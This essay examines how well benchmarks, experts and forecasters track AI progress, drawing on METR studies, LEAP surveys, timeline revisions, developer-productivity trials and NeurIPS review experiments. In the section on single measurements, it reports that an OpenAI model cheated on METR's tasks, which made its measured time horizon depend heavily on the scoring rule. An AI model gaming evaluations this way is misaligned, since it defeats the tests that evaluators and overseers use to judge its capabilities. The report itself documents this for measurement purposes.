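In a much larger 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 repairs by five AI models and 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers weren't told which repairs were which. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR treated that as the highest acceptance rate a model could reasonably reach. If they accepted 34% of a model's repairs, for example, its adjusted score was 50%.

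Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the automated tests. The models' adjusted scores were about 24 points lower than their benchmark scores. Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the code did not fix the fault or broke something else. The difference is even more striking in METR's time-horizon units. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when the automated tests decided what counted as success, but only about eight minutes when the maintainers did. (METR considers these estimates less stable than its percentages.)

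These results may help explain why experienced programmers in an earlier METR trial worked more slowly with AI. They don't establish a lasting limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to criticism. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. It also notes that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latest in the study, might have different results.

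The study is also much better evidence about how capable AI is than about how fast it is improving. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference was only weakly significant. When METR counted only models that had been the best available on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error. SWE-bench Verified would therefore have badly misled someone judging how much finished work AI could do, though it may not have misled them about whether AI was improving.

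Results from paid freelance projects also suggest that AI can be far from matching professionals and still be improving quickly. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, uses human judges to compare AI's work with that of the professional who was paid for the project. The best AI system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, a sixfold increase that came partly from better software around the model. That rate is still low, and a reader who looked only at the model's 95% on SWE-bench Verified would expect far too much from it as a freelancer.

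### When scores make AI look weaker than it is

Four of the survey's five benchmarks are now close to saturation. Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a perfect score on Cybench in April. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* shows that the leading system had reached 90.2% on a rebuilt version of OSWorld by August, compared with 72.4% for computer science students on the original tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the three tiers of a corrected FrontierMath that the original benchmark covered.

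Once scores are this high, they can fail to show large differences in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks. People who compared the two models had concluded that they were about equally good at hacking, but many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, and some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview.

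Faulty answers can also make a problem look too hard for AI. When Epoch AI built FrontierMath, second reviews of a sample suggested that about one problem in 20 contained an error. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* allowed for errors in 10% of problems and concluded that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced in June 2026 that the new version addressed errors in 42% of problems. The corrections raised models' scores but left their order much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The survey's forecast of 40% was therefore an accurate forecast of the score on a faulty test, and models were probably better at mathematics than that score suggested.

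Replacing a benchmark doesn't necessarily solve these problems. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the new benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some of the broken tasks reject correct code and others accept incomplete code, so scores could be too high or too low. Each replacement also interrupts the series of past scores, which leaves forecasters a shorter trend to extrapolate.

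## How much forecasters change their minds when new results arrive

The changes people make to their forecasts after new evidence show more about how they judge results than their predictions of benchmark scores do. Researchers can ask people beforehand how much a result would change their minds, or ask them for the same forecast before and after real results arrive.

### Results that would change a forecast

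METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran using hypothetical results. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines greater computing power with better algorithms. For example, effective compute grows fourfold if a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much to reach a given performance. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

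The experts' median forecast for acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concluded that seeing how AI does on such projects would settle most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration.

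Nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. Their change from 8% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 2.5, while the experts' change from 20% to 20.5% multiplies them by 1.03. Oddly, such a dramatic result would leave the experts' median almost unchanged. They may have already expected AI to manage these projects, or they may have thought another constraint, such as the supply of computing power, would hold progress back. Individual experts could also have changed their forecasts without moving the median much.

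Anyone who says a result would raise their forecast, as the superforecasters did, should also lower it if the result fails to appear. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold with and without the result, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Someone who says 8% now and 18% after a success can therefore give success at most a 44% chance, since 44% of 18% is already 8%. If they give it a 30% chance, a failure should lower their forecast to just under 4%.

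Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems in AI Digest's survey. Many already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. One participant also thought developers would train models for the test, even if unintentionally. A forecaster who gave these answers but changed their mind sharply after AI beat humans on RE-Bench would be overreacting by their own standard.

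The groups still disagreed widely about how faster progress would affect society. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were divided about that and doubted that AGI would have such effects.

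These figures are only suggestive because there were just 18 participants. The "experts" were not typical AI researchers. METR chose them for technical research or for experience in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. On several questions, participants' answers differed by a factor of about a thousand, which makes some of the averages less reliable.

### Asking the same people again

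The Forecasting Research Institute uses its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to record how people respond to real AI results. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. It repeats some questions so it can compare the same person's answers over time.

In summer 2025 LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Participants divided 100% among the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's average. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports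 the results of asking again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are larger than they look, because raising an average by 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability from "as important as electricity" to "as important as agriculture". In 2025 the superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often chose a technology of the century.

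The averages don't show how much individual estimates moved in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. Nine months of AI progress could hardly have given so many informed people good reasons to make large changes in opposite directions. Some of them probably interpreted the scale differently the second time, so a change in one person's answer is weak evidence of a change of mind. The group averages are more reliable, but nobody can check before 2040 whether they moved by the right amount.

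The wording of another LEAP question can make updates hard to interpret. Forecasters read scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Critics objected that anyone who expected less had no suitable option. A researcher at the institute replied that "best match" also covered slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

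A more serious objection was that the institute had misreported the answers. It first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and an expert who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The predicted share equals a probability only if the whole panel would agree in every possible future and the expert averages over those futures. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. A higher number in a later survey could mean that experts expect faster progress or that they expect their colleagues to be more easily impressed.

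LEAP avoided this confusion in its spring 2026 question about AGI. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year they would agree if that happened. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

### Time-horizon forecasts that dated quickly

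Respondents to the same survey also forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

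Participants had an outdated starting point, as with the Cybench record in AI Digest's survey. Anthropic had announced the model in April, and METR notes that there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it, so AI abilities did not double in those three weeks.

The experts also seem to have extended METR's original trend, since a rise from 1.5 hours to their median of 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But when LEAP asked when AI would reach eight hours at 80% success, the median expert chose 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Participants may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may not have compared their two answers.

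Ajeya Cotra's forecast became outdated almost as fast. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. On 5 March, Cotra replaced this forecast on Planned Obsolescence with a guess of more than 100 hours, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

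Part of this revision is simple arithmetic, since continuing the old trend from 12 hours in February gives about 35 hours by December. Reaching 100 hours by then would require doubling slightly more often than every three and a half months. The new measurement alone could not justify that faster pace, because its error range was very wide and the lower end, 5.3 hours, was barely above the previous record.

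Cotra therefore relied on other evidence, described in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), imperfectly but better than most people had expected. Cotra also doubted that time horizons would mean much beyond a few weeks, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones.

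One of Cotra's forecasts ended up unchanged. In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters thought this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 Cotra again thought it was about right. Someone comparing only the two published numbers would think the new model had made no difference.

METR's next major update came on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well below the 100 hours Cotra predicted in March. Cotra was right to raise the forecast after Opus 4.6 but may have raised it too far. The comparison is rough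 because METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. LEAP's medians now look far too low if horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar rate.

### How much a single measurement can support

In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the AI abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A result from June shows the difficulty of measuring them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Depending on the scoring rule, the model's time horizon was either below the range Cotra had given in January or far above it.

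Even without cheating, the estimates depend on how METR analyses its data. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error in those times moves a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasters therefore have better reason to update on a change in the trend across many models than on one model's record.

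However, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who judged progress only by the number of doublings would have overrated the earlier increase and underrated the later one.

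The new measurements also don't settle the dispute about practical ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's data, with figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These horizons were converted from scores on a general capability index, and the conversion may account for some of the difference. Still, a forecaster predicting when AI will replace researchers has good reason to give a benchmark record less weight than a forecaster predicting the next record.

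### New evidence or a new model

Forecasters can also change their forecasts because they have changed their methods. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months and publishes its reasons. Its main milestone had been the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November it was focusing on the superhuman AI researcher, a similar milestone for a company's whole research staff. The table shows how the forecasts of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed.

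| Revision | Change in forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Later | A new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | New AI models, METR's revised tasks and different assumptions |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two new forecasting methods and new data |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; in August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of it before 2029 | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic |

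In the April revision, Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to 4.5. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites both the results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and the switch to METR's revised set of tasks. The results were new evidence about AI, but the switch was partly a change in the method of measurement, and METR (2026) acknowledged that it slightly altered what the time horizon measures.

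Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. It accounts for less if doublings speed up as AI approaches the milestone. Opus 4.6 affected the forecast twice, once through its measured horizon and again through Kokotajlo's impression of it. The two are hardly independent evidence, though using both isn't necessarily double counting, since people can learn things about a model that its score doesn't capture.

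In August the group added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, as one METR result suggests, the same calculation gives spring 2029.

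Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. Only some members had assumed this before, so the August dates are not fully comparable with earlier ones.

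New evidence was the main cause of November's much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was making research progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

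When something happens that was so unlikely under a model, the model itself may be wrong. For one of its new forecasts, the group kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and these had the superhuman AI researcher arriving in February 2027. This method still relies on the model for later dates, even though the model failed to predict current results. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

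The evidence is also uncertain and mostly private. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up at the low end would have departed much less from the model's predictions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders could not see what moved these forecasts most, however well they judged the published results.

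### Whether small updates show under-reaction

Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction may be responding too little to each new result. A consistent forecaster can't expect their own probability to rise, because if they expect to say 20% next month, they should say 20% now. A predictable series of small upward revisions therefore probably means that the forecaster is still adjusting to old results.

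Even an accurate forecaster can revise a forecast upward many times in a row. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 10% chance each, and one of them happens. The forecast for that event has to rise from 10% to 100%, often in many small steps, while the other nine fall to zero. Anyone who looks only at the event that happened will think the forecaster was always too low. Fast AI progress could be an unlikely event that happened, and it would raise many forecasts at once.

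Each month that passes without a milestone rules out the earliest dates, which should push the expected date a little later. Repeated moves to earlier dates are therefore somewhat more suspicious than repeated increases in a probability. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier three times in a row in 2026, but if earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. The largest move also followed a report that did not exist when the group made its August forecast.

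Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, may have overreacted to new results. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15% during 2025. Time horizons were growing faster than their historical rate, but Greenblatt had thought they might grow even faster. One reader asked whether the lower estimate put too much weight on the release of a single model.

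By spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had raised the estimate back to just under 30%, because AI had done better than expected on large software projects whose results are easy and cheap to check. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such work to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seemed to be about 20 times as long. The first revision had cut the odds almost in half and the second more than doubled them, so the two sets of results together moved the estimate only slightly from its original 25%.

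Cotra's record doesn't show a consistent bias either. In the March post, Cotra calls the mistake another underestimate, but Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high. A proper test would compare revisions with later errors on many separate questions. If forecasters under-react, the forecasts they have just raised should still turn out too low on average, and those they have just lowered should still be too high. LEAP's repeated questions could eventually provide the data for this test.

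The best sign of under-reaction so far comes from superforecasters. In 2022 they gave less weight than experts did to recent progress in language models, and between 2025 and 2026 they raised their estimates of AI's importance by about twice as much as experts did. In both cases they started with lower expectations than the experts and then had to catch up. Those who had noticed this pattern could have moved towards the experts sooner. By spring 2026 doing so would no longer have helped, because superforecasters expected both AGI and an eight-hour time horizon earlier than experts did.

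## Experiments on whether specialists can predict research results

Many of LEAP's questions will take years to resolve. Experiments can test specialists' judgement sooner, by asking them to predict a result they haven't seen or by asking two groups to judge the same work separately.

### Choosing between two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers could tell which of two ideas would work better. One pair described two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to break its safety rules), and researchers had to predict which would succeed more often. The correct answer was the idea that had won on more benchmarks in a published paper, and random guessing would be right half the time.

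The 25 participants study how computers process language, and about two-thirds had published on the topic they judged. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher on each of the five topics, and together these five were right 60% of the time. This isn't evidence of skill, because each topic had about nine pairs, and when five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them gets about 69% right on average.

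The majority vote covered only 45 pairs, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and the researchers may have been somewhat better than chance. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging part of their test. But the result would be very unlikely if specialists could usually recognise the better idea.

Wen and colleagues then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers. This system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the researchers, but that lead could be luck. Its 77% accuracy on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which also covered fields such as computer vision and robotics, is better evidence that it had learned something. No researchers judged the full test, so it can't show how far ahead of them the system was.

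Models without this training scored about 50%, even with the same search tool, and Wen and colleagues concluded that they were only guessing. But each model was given every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose the correct idea both times. Independent random guesses would score 25% under this rule, so the untrained models may have been a little better than chance at predicting which ideas would work.

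A model could also score well if its training data or search results contained the answers. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each idea. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This check for leaked answers is well designed, but 33 pairs are too few for a conclusive result.

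Another worry was that the system might rely on superficial cues, such as how complicated an idea sounded. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make it more likely to choose them. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible cues and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a cue favoured the winning idea and 69% when it did not. It may have used some of these cues, but they can't explain most of its success. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that smaller models with similar training matched or beat the leading general models, though only on language research.

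These results give the bottleneck claim some support. Older papers and short descriptions of the ideas contained information about what would work, and the researchers apparently failed to use it. But a researcher choosing a project would normally think for longer than nine minutes and could run a small test first. Predicting which method will perform better is also a narrower task than judging what that result would mean.

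### Forecasting METR's trial of AI tools

METR asked forecasters how much AI would speed up real work in a trial of experienced programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

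Becker and colleagues also gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the average effect. Predicting a percentage has no chance level, unlike choosing between two ideas, so the simplest comparison is with a forecast that AI would make no difference. In the trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

| Forecast or estimate | Change in time with AI | Error, in percentage points |
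|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | 39% less | 58 |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less | 57 |
| Developers, before the work | 24% less | 43 |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 39 |
| No difference | 0% | 19 |

The machine learning experts predicted no better than the economists, despite their technical knowledge of AI. The developers came closer, perhaps because they knew the projects. Their predictions of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they understood their own work fairly well. But they misjudged AI's effect on it, and months of using the tools barely changed their minds.

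The experts' error was partly understandable. Earlier experiments had found that AI reduced the time needed for artificial programming tasks by 21% and 56%, but METR's developers were working on large, mature projects that they already knew well. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with the projects and the projects' size and maturity both contributed to the slowdown. An expert could therefore have read the earlier experiments correctly and still been wrong to apply them to this setting. The experts also had little financial reason to be careful. Most could earn up to $50, but the payment fell with the square of the error, so a forecast that was off by 0.2 in the predicted ratio of times cost them only $2.

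All of these forecasts concern one trial, and the size of the slowdown it found was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' forecast was off by 26 percentage points. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more reliable lesson than the slowdown.

### What METR's later studies changed

The slowdown is no longer good evidence of how AI affects programmers' work. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

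METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. These problems make the size of the speed-up uncertain, but METR believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

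The experts who predicted a large speed-up were wrong about the AI of early 2025, but may have had a reasonable idea of where it was heading. Anyone who concluded from the slowdown that AI would remain useless to experienced programmers would have underestimated it. Becker and colleagues warned against this conclusion because better models might soon speed up the same developers.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are still questionable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. This may be because people use AI to quickly do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR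 also examined seven responses that claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work in two cases, and was confident that both people had exaggerated.

Estimates based on output also need strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Under a standard economic formula, research output then grows with the square root of code output, so eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and research output grows about 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate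 was that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI. Participants all tried to make the same model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested only one task and did not measure how much either model helped compared with working without AI.

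A forecaster could judge an AI model's programming ability correctly and still overestimate what a company would gain from it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents increased coding productivity more than they increased the output of finished software. With agents, code review limited the gains because colleagues took longer to check changes and asked for more revisions.

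### Two committees judging the same papers

Peer review is closer to judging importance, because reviewers assess finished work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two independent committees review about a tenth of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, which the two had run as programme chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the larger repeat in 2021.

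| Result | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of each conference's list of accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) similarly concluded from the 2014 experiment that peer review was noticeably better than random but had much room for improvement. Some of the disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have been either accepted or rejected. In 2021, treating the closest decisions as agreements would have lowered the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%.

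The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the 882 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one match. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that these choices were more subjective because they also depended on whether a paper would interest a wide audience. Wide interest is part of what people mean by importance, so the low agreement suggests that specialists may not reliably identify the few results that matter most.

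Authors overestimated their own papers' chances of acceptance. In 2021 the median author gave a paper a 70% chance, but the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. Always predicting 70% would have given a Brier score of 0.39 (lower is better), twice the 0.19 from always predicting the acceptance rate. Co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, so disagreement about papers' quality isn't just a result of reviewers knowing less than authors.

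Specialists did predict one result well, which was how often the 2014 committees would disagree. Cortes forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median answer on a public forecasting site was around 30%. Yet many researchers had not worked out what such a figure implied, and were shocked to learn that half the accepted papers would have changed. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so if they disagreed on a quarter of all papers, only about half of each committee's choices could match.

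### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with how many citations each paper had about seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result. A correlation of 0 would mean no straight-line relationship between the scores and this measure, and 1 would mean a perfect one.

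Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.05 between reviewers' quality scores and citations among 414 accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because papers were selected based on their scores, so scores vary less among accepted papers, which weakens the correlation. Still, the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

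The quality score is not quite a fair test, because it also covered technical soundness and reviewers were not trying to predict citations. A separate question asked whether the work could have a major impact on some part of the field. The answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, explaining less than 3% of the variation, and the two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27 with each other. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation with citations, 0.25, possibly because clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are easier for others to use.

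Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance. Cortes and Lawrence point out that they don't capture a paper's use in industry or its influence on public policy and public understanding. A method that companies quietly adopt may have few citations, and a useful dataset or a fashionable topic can attract thousands. Acceptance at a famous conference can itself bring a paper more readers. The weak correlations therefore show that reviewers were bad at predicting academic attention, which only partly overlaps with importance.

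### Whether AI could supply the missing judgement

If good judgement is scarce among specialists, AI systems might provide more of it. They have recently become much better at general forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares them with superforecasters on questions taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and on questions generated automatically from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from forecasting sites and markets, which more often require judgement about unusual events.

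The institute acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and AI systems now answer different questions. It adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

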